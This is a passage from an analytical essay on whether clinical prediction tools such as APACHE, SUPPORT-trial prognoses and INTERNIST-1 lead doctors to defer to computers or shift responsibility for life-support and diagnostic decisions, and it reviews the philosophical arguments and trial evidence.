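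Even a perfectly accurate probability of death would not settle how to treat a patient. Suppose that two patients each have a 90% risk of dying. One wants every chance of survival, and the other has told her family that she would refuse weeks on a ventilator. Their doctors should probably treat them differently, but the equation does not include their wishes. The risk is also based on what happened to earlier patients under the treatment they received, so a doctor cannot use it to determine how much difference another week of treatment would make to a particular patient.

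### Why a computer cannot take the blame

Friedman and Kahn set out their warning in a 1992 paper, *Human Agency and Responsible Computing*. Friedman included it in a 1997 collection from CSLI Publications, and Weckert (2007) reprinted it in *Computer Ethics*. The paper is mainly about the design of computer systems, and APACHE takes up about a page of it.

Friedman and Kahn begin with an example from John Snapper, in which a closed-loop system gives a patient the wrong drug because it cannot check as many things as a doctor at the bedside can. To decide whether the system could be even partly responsible, they compare two deaths on a mountain. In one, the ground shifts and a boulder rolls onto a hiker. In the other, someone who wants the hiker dead pushes the boulder. Someone is to blame only in the second case, because it involves beliefs, desires and a free choice. They conclude that nothing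 can be morally responsible unless it has such states of mind, which philosophers call intentionality.

Friedman and Kahn then consider two ways to put people and computers on the same level. One is to deny that human intentions cause anything. They concede that nobody can prove this false, but they see no evidence for it and point out that nobody could live by it. People would have to stop distinguishing between accidental and intended harm, for example.

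The other way is to credit computers with intentions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had claimed that even a thermostat has beliefs about whether a room is too hot. Friedman and Kahn counter this view with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines himself in a room with Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules so well that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer also manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle holds that it does not understand them either. Friedman and Kahn acknowledge a large debate over the argument but think he has defended it well. They limit their conclusion to computers as people could then conceive of them, and allow that something other than a brain might one day have a mind.

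A reader who rejects Searle's argument can still accept Friedman and Kahn's warning about doctors. Even if APACHE had beliefs and intentions, a doctor who followed it without thinking would be much like one who automatically agreed with a senior colleague, and she would still owe her patient an account of the decision. The argument about intentionality adds support for Ladd's view that a program cannot share the blame.

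### How advice could become a decision

According to Friedman and Kahn, people can lose sight of their own responsibility in two ways. A system can reduce them to a mechanical role in which they barely understand the purpose of their actions, so they stop feeling accountable for the results. Or the system can seem to have its own intentions, so they hold it responsible. Friedman and Kahn drew some evidence of how readily people overestimate a computer from a simulated nuclear emergency in which plant operators used an expert system. The operators had learned about the system's limitations beforehand, but still expected it to know about cooling system failures that nobody had entered.

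Friedman and Kahn first imagine APACHE as a closed-loop system that determines when to withdraw life support and then turns off the machines. The system would look to the family like a purposeful decision maker, and the staff could distance themselves from the decision to end a life.

Friedman and Kahn recognise that nobody was recommending this. They quote researchers who wrote that "Computer predictions should never dictate clinical decisions", because factors other than physiological data often matter. They say APACHE seems to avoid both problems when it is used as a consultation tool. But they warn that if APACHE continues to perform well, the staff will probably trust it more, and its recommendations will gain authority among doctors generally. Acting on them may become routine. Eventually even an experienced doctor may find it hard to disagree, because to challenge APACHE "would be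 to challenge the medical community". The program would then in effect be a closed-loop system.

This sequence combines all three claims in the fear. The growth of trust concerns individuals, the pressure not to disagree concerns institutions, and the staff's distance from the decision concerns ownership. Friedman and Kahn present the sequence as hypothetical, using words such as "likely" and "may", and they cite no hospital where it happened. A hospital could also stop partway, with doctors who trust the predictions completely but still decide with each family what to do about them.

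The sequence starts with good performance and can occur even if the program makes no mistakes. This makes it different from automation bias and harder to address by improving the software. The evidence that Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed supports relying on an accurate prediction, but a decision to withdraw treatment also depends on what the patient wants and what her life would be like if she survived.

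The program's record of good performance could also become worthless once doctors acted on its predictions. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 95% chance of death, but 20 would survive with full treatment. If the staff withdraw life support from all 100, nearly all of them will die, and the program will look slightly too optimistic. A committee reviewing its accuracy each year, as Kuflik's periodic oversight would require, would find no sign of the error. Friedman and Kahn do not make this point, but it strengthens their case.

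Friedman and Kahn's description of APACHE is less reliable. They call it a model that "determines when to withdraw life support" and say that nobody had yet used it clinically. APACHE II produces a probability, not a decision about life support, and a hospital in Cleveland had been using it for several years to review its results. The description fits much better with a program that Chang and two colleagues tested in 1989, which analysed trends in daily APACHE II scores to identify patients who would die. The warning against letting predictions dictate decisions also appears to come from Chang's article, which begins on page 1091, since Friedman and Kahn cite page 1096.

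When a program gives only a probability, whoever sets the threshold for withdrawing treatment has made a policy and can answer for it. But a program that sorts patients into those who will die and those whose fate is uncertain already has a threshold built in, and the doctors who use it may never discuss where that threshold should be.

### What designers could do about it

Friedman and Kahn's most detailed remedy is to stop making computers resemble people. They recommend interfaces in which users act directly on objects, for example by dragging a file to a picture of a dustbin to delete it, because this makes it obvious who is acting. The remedy makes sense for a program like ELIZA, which held conversations, but it would do little for APACHE, which gives a number and doesn't resemble a person.

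For systems that support decisions, Friedman and Kahn recommend participatory design, in which a system's future users help decide what it is for and how it works. In their example, hospital nurses helped design a computer-based record-keeping system. They expected users who had shaped a system to see themselves as responsible for its use. The idea is reasonable, but a record-keeping system does not predict which patients will die, and most of the staff using a program after ten years will have had no part in its design. Letting doctors help set the local rules for using a prediction, and reconsider those rules later, would probably help more.

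### The moral buffer

In 2006, Cummings used the APACHE example to illustrate her "moral buffer". She imagines a staff member saying that the decision to turn off life support was the computer's and not their own. She argues that overworked staff might come to treat the program's output as a rule of thumb and then as the default.

Cummings bases part of her argument on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were actually fake. When participants could see the other person, 70% refused, but only 35% refused when that person was out of sight and out of contact. Cummings thinks a computer interface can create a similar distance between people and the victims of their actions.

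This fits a missile launched from a thousand miles away better than it fits intensive care. A doctor who withdraws life support usually examines the patient, talks to the family and may be there when the patient dies. If distance were the main cause, she should be among the least likely to shift responsibility to a computer. Cummings also suggests that people may treat an automated system as an independent agent with legitimate authority, which fits hospitals better. She mentions airline pilots who ask of their flight computers, "What is it doing?" People see a system this way particularly when it acts on its own and gives its users little feedback, but APACHE II does not act on its own, and anyone can check its arithmetic.

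She also assumes that APACHE "has consistently made accurate recommendations", which is doubtful given the results from Cleveland and Britain. She relies on Friedman and Kahn for what happens in hospitals, and develops their thought experiment without adding observations of intensive-care staff. She suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to feel less responsible in groups. That might be harmful in intensive care, where a nurse or second doctor may be the person who notices that the prediction does not fit the patient.

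### Interviews with 29 students

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) report some direct evidence on blaming computers. They interviewed 29 computer science students at a Californian research university for an hour and a half each about two cases of computer error. In one, a system gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a system rejected a qualified job applicant. The interviewers varied how much control people had over the computer. It either worked alone, had a junior operator such as a hospital orderly, or had an expert such as the patient's doctor overseeing it.

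Most of the students (79%) thought that computers could make decisions, and 45% thought that they could have intentions. About a fifth (21%) consistently blamed the computer for the error. The level of human control did not significantly affect how often students blamed the computer, but because six or fewer students did so, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

Of the reasons students gave for blaming the computer, 96% were that it had played a part in the events leading to the harm. When they blamed people, they mostly said that somebody had failed to meet a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. So some of the students who blamed the computer may have meant only that it caused the harm, and Kuflik also accepted that computers can be responsible in that sense. Every student who thought that computers make decisions also thought that these differ from human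 decisions.

Friedman and Millett had tried to recruit equal numbers of men and women, but so few women were studying the subject that all 29 participants were men. With only 29 participants, even a random sample would mean that the true share of such students who blame the computer could be anywhere from about 10% to 38%. The students were not doctors, and they were judging other people's accidents, whereas the fear is that professionals will feel less responsible for their own decisions.

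Cummings concludes from these interviews that computers can erode accountability. This assumes that people who blame a computer blame other people less. That may be true of some users, but a student could blame the computer and still hold the doctor fully responsible. The study does show that knowing how computers work doesn't always stop people from blaming them.

### The case for using the predictions

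Friedman and Kahn had quoted the researchers' advice to use the program only for consultation and were asking whether hospitals would follow it, so the advice itself is a weak reply to them. A better reply has to defend the use of predictions in practice. Knaus, Douglas Wagner and Joanne Lynn discussed this in a 1991 article in Science on the science and ethics of predicting short-term deaths among critically ill patients. The ethics depend partly on the science, because predictions that are wrong too often cannot justify withdrawing treatment, however carefully a hospital explains them to the family.

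In 1994 John Luce and Robert Wachter argued that using prognostic scores is as ethically appropriate as using clinical judgment. There is a good case for this. Long before APACHE, intensive-care doctors were withdrawing treatment based on predictions drawn from their memories of other patients. Any objection to judging an individual by a group's results therefore applies to clinical judgment too. Scores are also more consistent and easier to check.

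The comparison holds for predictions but is less convincing for accountability. A family can ask a doctor why she expects the patient to die, and can tell her things that might change her mind. They can't do either with an equation, so somebody has to be willing to explain its prediction and depart from it. An error in a widely used score can also affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas one doctor's bad habits affect only her own patients. These are reasons to keep a doctor involved who has formed her own view, though not to ignore the scores.

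Chang, Lee and Jacobs (1989), in *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients*, compared predictions by doctors and nurses with those of a computer program. Every day, two doctors and the nursing sisters in an intensive-care unit classified each patient as certain to die or as having an unknown outcome. The program based its predictions on the trend in each patient's daily scores. The staff wrongly predicted death in 7.7% to 16.7% of cases, depending on who was predicting, and the program never did. Nobody acted on the predictions, so a prediction of death could not cause the death it predicted.

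This is the kind of good performance that Friedman and Kahn expected to start the slide into automatic obedience. It is a weaker argument for letting the program overrule a doctor who wants to stop treatment than it seems, because a program can avoid false predictions of death by predicting very few deaths. Suppose 30 of 100 patients die and a program identifies only the 10 most hopeless cases. It makes no false predictions, but it doesn't help doctors with the other 20, whose cases may involve most of the difficult decisions.

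The numbers also look small. One error in 13 is 7.7%, and one in six is 16.7%, so a handful of patients may account for the whole difference, though larger counts could produce the same percentages. A common rule of thumb is that if no errors occur in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n. If the program had predicted 30 deaths without a mistake, its true rate of false predictions could be as high as 10%, which is within the staff's range. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 in 100 of the program's predictions of death were wrong, a hospital would need about 300 of them, all correct, and would have to keep treating all 300 patients to find out.

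## What intensive-care doctors did with computed predictions

Friedman and Kahn expected doctors to trust a prediction program more as it proved reliable, until acting on its output became routine. Between 1992 and 1994, around the time their warning appeared, researchers in a large American trial gave doctors computed predictions for thousands of very ill patients. Two of the researchers, William Knaus and Douglas Wagner, had helped develop APACHE. The team hoped the predictions would change what doctors did.

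### The SUPPORT trial

The Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, known as SUPPORT, took place in five teaching hospitals. Its patients had at least one of nine life-threatening conditions, such as coma, cirrhosis, advanced lung cancer or the failure of several organs, and 47% of them died within six months. Many, but not all, spent time in intensive care.

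In the first phase of their study, the researchers only observed. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports that when patients preferred not to be resuscitated, only 47% of their doctors knew it. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care. The researchers concluded that many people were dying slowly on life support, and that doctors with better predictions might stop it sooner. They saw this change as an improvement and tried to bring it about, although it was close to the change in behaviour that Friedman and Kahn feared.

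The second phase was a controlled trial with 4,804 patients. The researchers grouped the doctors by specialty and assigned the groups at random, so that 2,652 patients had doctors who received the predictions and 2,152 had doctors who did not. The predictions covered a patient's chance of being alive on each day for the next six months, the likely outcome of resuscitation, and the likely level of disability after two months. A specially trained nurse also talked to the patient, the family and the staff about the patient's wishes and what to expect.

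The table shows the results. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

| Outcome | Ratio, predictions to no predictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
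| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

The researchers detected no change in care, and the trial was large enough that they probably would have detected a big one. If the predictions had persuaded doctors to abandon treatment early, dying patients would have spent fewer days in intensive care, but the confidence interval for that outcome extends only to a reduction of about 13%. The result is more striking because nurses gave the doctors a good deal of encouragement to use the predictions.

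### Independent judgment or unread reports

Most of the predictions in SUPPORT reached the doctors; otherwise the study would be weak evidence about deference. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that the medical team had the report on time in 83% of cases on the third day. SUPPORT's nurses averaged 3.5 contacts with doctors per patient, against 8.5 with the patients themselves. These figures do not show how many doctors read the reports or considered them, and a doctor who ignored a report has not shown that she could resist one.

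Some doctors may have learned nothing new from the computed predictions. In *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn compared the program's estimates with those of 484 doctors for 1,757 of SUPPORT's cancer patients. On average, the doctors' estimates, the program's estimates and the actual survival rates were almost identical at two and six months. For individual patients, the doctor and the program often disagreed, and the doctor was about as likely to be more optimistic as more pessimistic. Those disagreements would test whether doctors deferred to the program, but SUPPORT's main results average over them, so they do not show how often doctors gave up their own estimates or whether they were right to do so.

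*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) compared the program's predictions with doctors' independent ones. According to *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit* (Keegan, Gajic and Afessa, 2011), a combination of the two was better at identifying patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die. The doctors must therefore have noticed things that the program's variables missed, and the combined estimate would have lost that information if they had copied the program's numbers. This finding complicates the case for deference that Dawes, Faust and Meehl made.

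Zhong and Lynn thought that habit explained the trial's failure. Where SUPPORT patients died depended strongly on how many hospital beds were available locally, which suggested to them that the "usual course of care" was more powerful than information or patients' preferences. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, a protocol, describes the default in most intensive-care units as continuing aggressive treatment, often without reconsidering it. A doctor can ignore a gloomy prediction simply by carrying on, but to act on it she has to raise the subject with a frightened family and then write an order. Friedman and Kahn imagined a program whose advice takes effect unless someone objects, but in these hospitals it was the existing routine that continued unless someone objected.

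Critics offered many other explanations, for example that doctors found the nurses easy to ignore, that the reports presented the information badly, and that the whole approach was too polite. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted the published explanations into 11 categories, examined ten, and judged each of the ten inadequate to explain the failure. Several of these researchers had run the trial, so they had some reason to defend how it was carried out. The point about politeness would be hard to dismiss in any case, because no doctor had to follow the predictions or explain a departure from them.

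The trial is good evidence that doctors do not defer to a prediction just because it is accurate and in front of them. It is weaker evidence that they used independent judgment, because the result would have been the same if they had never read the report, already agreed with it or followed their usual routine. The trial also lasted only two years, and Friedman and Kahn were describing a change that would take longer. But some years after the trial, Rubenfeld observed in *Hippocrates in the ICU* that few clinicians ever calculated an APACHE score before discussing the end of life with a family. Keegan and colleagues, writing about 25 years after APACHE II appeared, would probably have seen signs of the change if it had happened, but they found little research on how such predictions affected doctors' behaviour.

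### When predictions changed treatment

In the Lancet in 1993, Murray and colleagues reported that computer predictions led doctors treating head injuries to use certain treatments more for patients with a good predicted outcome and less for patients with a poor one. The SUPPORT researchers looked for the same behaviour but did not find it.

An average can hide such a shift. Suppose a unit has 100 patients with a good outlook and 100 with a poor one, and 50 in each group receive an intensive treatment. After the doctors see predictions, they give it to 65 of the first group and 35 of the second. The total is still 100, so a researcher who counted only the total would find no change. SUPPORT's figure for hospital resources could conceal a similar shift. Its figure for days in intensive care before death is less likely to conceal one, because patients who died would mostly have had poor predictions,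 and their treatment hardly changed.

One possible reason for the difference is the kind of decision involved. A specialist can decide on her own authority to change how she uses a drug or a monitor, but several of SUPPORT's outcomes depended on conversations with patients and families. Predictions may have more influence over decisions that nobody outside the medical team sees.

The head-injury result does not by itself show that any doctor wrongly deferred to the program. If a treatment does most good for patients with a reasonable chance of recovery, reserving it for them is a sensible use of the prediction. But giving a patient less treatment can also help a prediction of a poor outcome come true. The program did not spread among doctors. Fifteen years later, researchers had published many models for predicting the outcome of brain injuries, but doctors did not use any of them widely.

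Knaus had already studied the question in intensive care. *Do Objective Estimates of Chances for Survival Influence Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw Treatment?* (Knaus, Rauss and colleagues, 1990) covered 25 French units and concentrated on patients with several failing organs. The researchers recorded decisions to limit or stop treatment during a first period and used the results to calculate survival probabilities. They planned to give doctors these probabilities every day during a second period, in which 17 of the units took part. Those units showed a small but statistically significant difference between the two periods.

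The predictions may have had some influence on doctors, but a small difference is far from the routine obedience that Friedman and Kahn described two years later. The study also compared the same units at different times, so a change in the patients or in attitudes to withdrawing treatment could explain part of the difference. Eight of the 25 units did not take part in the feedback. If their doctors were the most sceptical about prediction, results from the other 17 would overstate how much predictions influence doctors in general.

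### The same estimate, different care

If doctors deferred to predictions, those given the same prediction for the same patient should make similar decisions. In *Determinants in Canadian health care workers of the decision to withdraw life support*, Cook, Guyatt and colleagues (1995) described 12 hypothetical patients to staff at 37 Canadian hospitals. For two of the patients, each person chose one of five levels of care, ranging from comfort measures only to full intensive treatment with dialysis if necessary. According to Rubenfeld, each description included an APACHE prediction of the patient's chance of survival.

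More than half of the respondents chose the same option in only one of the 12 cases. In eight cases, more than 10% would have withdrawn life support and more than 10% would have treated the same patient with everything available. Choices varied with the city where respondents worked, the number of beds in their unit and the time since they graduated. Cook and colleagues thought the staff's own values might explain part of the variation.

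People sometimes cite the survey as evidence about doctors, but 1,070 of the 1,361 respondents were nurses, who usually do not make the final decision. The survey also had no comparison group that answered without the prediction, so the prediction may have had some influence by making the answers vary less. The survey does show that a survival estimate does not settle the decision for most staff. Their disagreement was not necessarily good, because for patients, care that depends on which doctor is on duty is a poor alternative to care that depends on a computer.

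A later survey asked doctors for their own predictions. For *Results from the national sepsis practice survey*, O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues (2009) wrote to American specialists about a man with pneumonia and septic shock, a severe infection that causes dangerously low blood pressure. They varied his age, his weight and whether he had early lung cancer, but his APACHE II score was always 25, which corresponds to a risk of death of roughly 53% for a patient with pneumonia.

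The doctors' median estimate, 47%, was fairly close, but the middle 90% of estimates ran from 17% to 78%. Even for one version of the patient, a 50-year-old of normal weight without cancer, they ran from 10% to 69%. The doctors were given only a score, not a computed probability, so the survey cannot show what they would have done with one. The wide ranges do show how far a computed probability could move their estimates.

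The study also shows why doctors and the equation disagree. The doctors rated a 70-year-old's risk of death 8.2 percentage points higher than a 50-year-old's, after allowing for weight and cancer. But APACHE II already includes age, so a 50-year-old with 25 points must have worse measurements than a 70-year-old with 25, and the equation gives both the same risk. Some of the doctors may have counted age twice. A doctor would be wrong to override the equation for that reason, but might well be right to override it because of early lung cancer, which the score does not include.

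The doctors did not base their recommendations to limit treatment on the probability of death alone. About 9% of their answers recommended some limit, usually only a do-not-resuscitate order. The odds of such a recommendation were nearly six times as high for a patient with early, potentially curable lung cancer, even after the researchers adjusted for the doctor's own predictions of death and disability.

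Decisions about real patients followed a similar pattern. *Examining choice to cease mechanical ventilation* (2004) reports on a study by the Canadian Critical Care Trials Group of patients on ventilators. Doctors' beliefs that the patient did not want life support and that survival was unlikely were often the best predictors of whether they withdrew ventilation, while age and severity of illness were less informative. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in the same research programme, doctors' predictions were strongly associated with later deaths in intensive care. A pessimistic doctor can therefore bring about the death she predicts without a computer, and nobody audits her predictions the way researchers audit APACHE's.

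### Recent trials of alerts and prompts

Newer systems deliver predictions automatically, so a doctor no longer has to calculate a score or open a report. In 2024, Lin and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Nature Medicine in which a program at hospitals in Taiwan estimated patients' risk of death from their electrocardiograms and warned doctors about those at high risk. These patients received more intensive care than similar patients whose doctors had no warning, and fewer of them died. The doctors treated a high predicted risk of death as a reason to do more, which is the opposite of what Friedman and Kahn feared.

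Whether a prediction leads to more or less treatment seems to depend on how the hospital presents it. The Taiwanese doctors received a warning of a danger they might still avert. In cancer care, researchers have used similar predictions to prompt discussions about dying. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (2023) describes a randomised trial at nine cancer clinics, where a program identified patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received weekly lists of these patients and, unless they opted out, a text message on the morning of each appointment. A weekly email also compared how often they and their colleagues had these conversations.

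Conversations with high-risk patients became more common, and fewer patients received cancer drugs close to death. These changes can hardly be called deference to a prediction, because a patient at the 10% threshold still had a 90% chance of surviving the six months, and the program did not recommend stopping treatment. The clinicians also received reminders and comparisons with colleagues, either of which could have changed their behaviour even if the list of patients had been much cruder. Still, the trial suggests that SUPPORT's predictions might have had more effect if they had come with a request for a specific action that day.

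Prompts can influence doctors without giving them a computed prediction. When researchers required intensive-care doctors to write down their own prediction of a patient's condition after three months, the doctors became substantially more willing to discuss withdrawing life support. Practical Reviews' *Nudging Toward Hospice* describes a larger trial of prompts in the electronic records of 17 intensive-care units in North Carolina, for patients who had a serious earlier illness and had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. Such a trial can show whether a reminder leads to earlier conversations or different care, but a change in either would not mean that doctors had adopted a computer's opinion.

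There is little direct evidence that individual doctors in intensive care follow wrong advice. Predictions can change treatment, as they did for head injuries and in Taiwan, but researchers have mostly measured average changes in care. They have rarely recorded each doctor's judgment before and after seeing a prediction, which they would need to do to count negative consultations.

### Scores in hospital rules

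Hospitals used APACHE mainly to compare their results, which involves no decision about an individual patient. Keegan and colleagues describe a programme that hospitals, doctors and employers in Cleveland set up to compare intensive-care units, using APACHE III to adjust for how ill the patients were. The programme showed that a whole community could make such comparisons, but the equation was out of date for those hospitals. Changes in when the hospitals discharged patients also distorted the results, because a patient who dies a day after moving to a nursing home does not count as a hospital death.

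These comparisons can still put pressure on doctors, because a unit with more deaths than predicted looks bad. Most of the equations leave out whether patients want life support. If a doctor respects a patient's refusal of a ventilator and the patient dies, the death may count against the unit just as a death from a medical mistake would. This gives doctors an incentive to keep patients alive, or to have them die elsewhere, rather than to withdraw treatment because a score is high. Keegan and colleagues list sanctions and the loss of a licence among the possible consequences for doctors with persistently poor results.

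Some units also used scores to decide whom to admit. *Remind physicians about those admissions criteria* (1999), an article for nurse managers, describes a cardiac unit at St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Boston that drew on APACHE III measures when it wrote its admission criteria. The unit's manager, Kathleen Rafferty, said nurses should combine them with their own experience and judgment. A representative of the company that sold APACHE III promoted this use, but the article concedes that the system cannot determine whether a particular patient belongs in intensive care.

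The main complaint in the article is that doctors ignored the criteria. Nurses said that when beds were short, doctors would order the admission of patients who did not qualify. The doctors usually won these disputes, and there was little the nurses could do. Pamela Hunt, a director of surgery in Indiana, advised nurses to cite the published criteria. A score can evidently give authority to people who challenge a doctor, as well as make it harder for the doctor to disagree.

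The use of activated protein C, a drug for severe sepsis, is a clearer example of doctors treating a score as a rule. The first large trial found that the drug reduced deaths, but a later analysis suggested that less severely ill patients might not benefit, and a second trial found no benefit for patients with APACHE II scores below 25. Keegan and colleagues write that doctors came to accept the score as a basis for giving the drug, although their review also cautions against using computed probabilities to decide an individual's treatment. Under a cut-off of 25, a patient with a heart rate of 110 might qualify when an otherwise identical patient with a heart rate of 109 would not.

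Evidence supported this rule, so doctors had a reason to follow it beyond a habit of obedience. But the rule depended on the belief that the drug worked in the sickest patients, and in 2011 the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, withdrew the drug after another trial found no benefit. Doctors who had carefully followed the cut-off had been selecting patients for a treatment that probably did not help them, and a more accurate score would not have changed that.

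The Covid-19 pandemic brought hospitals closer to using a score alone to decide who received life support. Many American protocols ranked patients partly by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. New York State's guidelines, published in 2015, gave patients with more than 11 points the lowest priority for a ventilator and had a triage officer or committee, rather than the patient's own doctor, apply the ranking. Staff would reassess patients after 48 hours and again after 120, and could take a ventilator away from anyone whose condition had not improved enough.

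As written, New York's guidelines meet most of the conditions for an institution turning advice into a rule. They also used the SOFA score for a new purpose. Keegan and colleagues note that researchers generally designed organ-failure scores to describe damage to organs, not to predict survival. But New York never put the guidelines into force during the surge of spring 2020, although its hospitals ran dangerously short of ventilators. There is little documented evidence that American hospitals refused or removed ventilators that year because of a SOFA score. Doctors may have rationed care informally, but they would have been using their own judgment under pressure.

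Of the three claims, the institutional one therefore has the most support in intensive care, though mainly for admission, one drug and emergencies that planners expected. In each case people wrote the rule openly and could revise it, unlike the gradual, unnoticed process that Friedman and Kahn describe. No hospital in this evidence had a standing rule to withdraw treatment above a certain predicted risk of death.

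### Whose decision it was

Researchers have hardly tested whether computed predictions make intensive-care doctors feel less responsible for such decisions. SUPPORT measured orders, pain and days of treatment, but not doctors' sense of responsibility. The indirect evidence suggests that predictions do not have this effect. If few doctors calculated a score before talking to a family, few could have told the family that the computer had decided. The Canadian doctors who withdrew ventilation seem to have relied on their own beliefs about the patient's wishes and chances.

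A doctor could still use a prediction selectively. Keegan and colleagues suggested that, until better studies were available, doctors should use the probabilities as a drunk uses a lamppost, "for support rather than illumination". They meant this as a caution against relying too heavily on the numbers, but using predictions only for support has its own risk. A doctor who has already decided to stop treatment may tell the family about a 90% risk of death but not mention a 60% one. The family may then think she based her decision on the prediction, even though she did not defer to the program.

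The pandemic protocols went further and deliberately took the decision away from the bedside doctor, both to make triage consistent and to spare doctors the distress of choosing between their own patients. This resembles Cummings's moral buffer, except that the doctor hands the decision to another person, who can be questioned about it. But a triage officer who applied New York's ranking strictly might have little to tell the family except that the patient had 12 points.

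## Diagnostic programs and prescribing alerts

The first diagnostic programs gave advice only when a doctor asked for it, while alerts in modern prescribing software interrupt doctors who haven't requested advice. Researchers have tested both kinds of advice more directly than the predictions used in intensive care, because several experiments compared people's decisions with and without the program.

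### How INTERNIST-1 ranked diseases

INTERNIST-1 was an expert system that covered most of internal medicine, whereas MYCIN had dealt only with infections. Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician at the University of Pittsburgh, built INTERNIST-1 in the 1970s with the computer scientist Harry Pople and a medical student, Randolph Miller, who later co-wrote the 1985 paper on the duties of doctors who use such programs. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the system when it held profiles of more than 500 diseases and had taken 15 person-years of work.

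Each profile listed the findings that can occur in the disease, such as symptoms and laboratory results, and gave two numbers for each. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease have the finding. Every finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which rated how important it is to explain the finding in any patient. The medical literature rarely contained exact figures, so most of these numbers were judgments, like MYCIN's certainty factors.

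To rank the possible diseases, the program converted the numbers into points.

| Value | Finding present and explained by the disease (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | -1 | -2 |
| 2 | +10 | -4 | -6 |
| 3 | +20 | -7 | -10 |
| 4 | +40 | -15 | -20 |
| 5 | +80 | -30 | -40 |

Suppose a patient has been drinking recently and has jaundice, a fever, and a liver biopsy showing Mallory bodies, which are clumps inside the liver cells. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, these findings have evoking strengths of 2, 1, 0 and 3, which earn 10 + 4 + 1 + 20 = 35 points. But the patient is eating normally, and loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease, so the score falls by 15. If the patient also has a finding with an import of 2 that alcoholic hepatitis does not explain, the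 score falls by another 6, to 14.

The program then identified the leading disease's competitors. Two diseases competed if, taken together, they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. If the leader had no competitors, or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest, the program announced it as the diagnosis. Otherwise it displayed questions that might distinguish the leader from its competitors. The leader's own score did not matter, so a disease that fitted the patient poorly could still be diagnosed if its competitors fitted much worse. After announcing a diagnosis, the program set aside every finding that the disease could explain and started again on the rest. It could not withdraw the diagnosis if later answers contradicted it.

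Miller and his colleagues tried INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which contained 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 of them right, the doctors who had treated the patients got 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The comparison favoured the program because the team had left out 23 other cases whose diagnoses were missing from its profiles. Still, the program's firm diagnoses were right 17 times out of 22, and the treating doctors' were right 23 times out of 31. On these small numbers, a doctor who accepted the program's firm diagnoses would have done about as well as one who accepted a colleague's.

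Miller and colleagues nevertheless judged the program too unreliable for use with patients. Its most common fault was attributing a finding to the wrong cause, which it did six times. In one case it treated low blood potassium as a result of a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Low potassium can contribute to that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The program also could not explain its reasoning properly, which would have made such a mistake hard for a user to find.

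### The case against the "Greek Oracle"

*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argued that the ambitious design of the early programs was one reason so few doctors had taken up diagnostic expert systems. In this "Greek Oracle" design, the doctor supplies the facts and receives a verdict. According to Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, Miller and Masarie objected that the design made no use of doctors' special skill in observing patients and gave doctors too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to a case.

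Another objection was that consultations took too long. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that they usually lasted 60 to 90 minutes, because the doctor had to translate the case into the program's own vocabulary and then wait for it to run. Few doctors needed that much help. Even with a difficult case, they could still do some of the diagnosis themselves and were more likely to be stuck on one part of the problem.

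Miller and Masarie therefore used the same disease profiles to build Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which ran on a desktop computer. A doctor could use it as an electronic textbook, such as to see which findings best confirm a suspicion of lupus. She could also enter a few findings and get a ranked list of diseases that might explain them. In Miller's example, a patient has a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood, and QMR listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. She could instead enter her own diagnosis, and the program would list the findings it explained, the expected findings she had not seen, and the most useful things to check next. QMR could also still run a full consultation in the style of INTERNIST-1.

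*Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002), a set of lecture slides, calls the doctor the system's "pilot". It also recommends that researchers evaluate the doctor and the program together, because a program's accuracy alone does not show what happens when somebody uses it.

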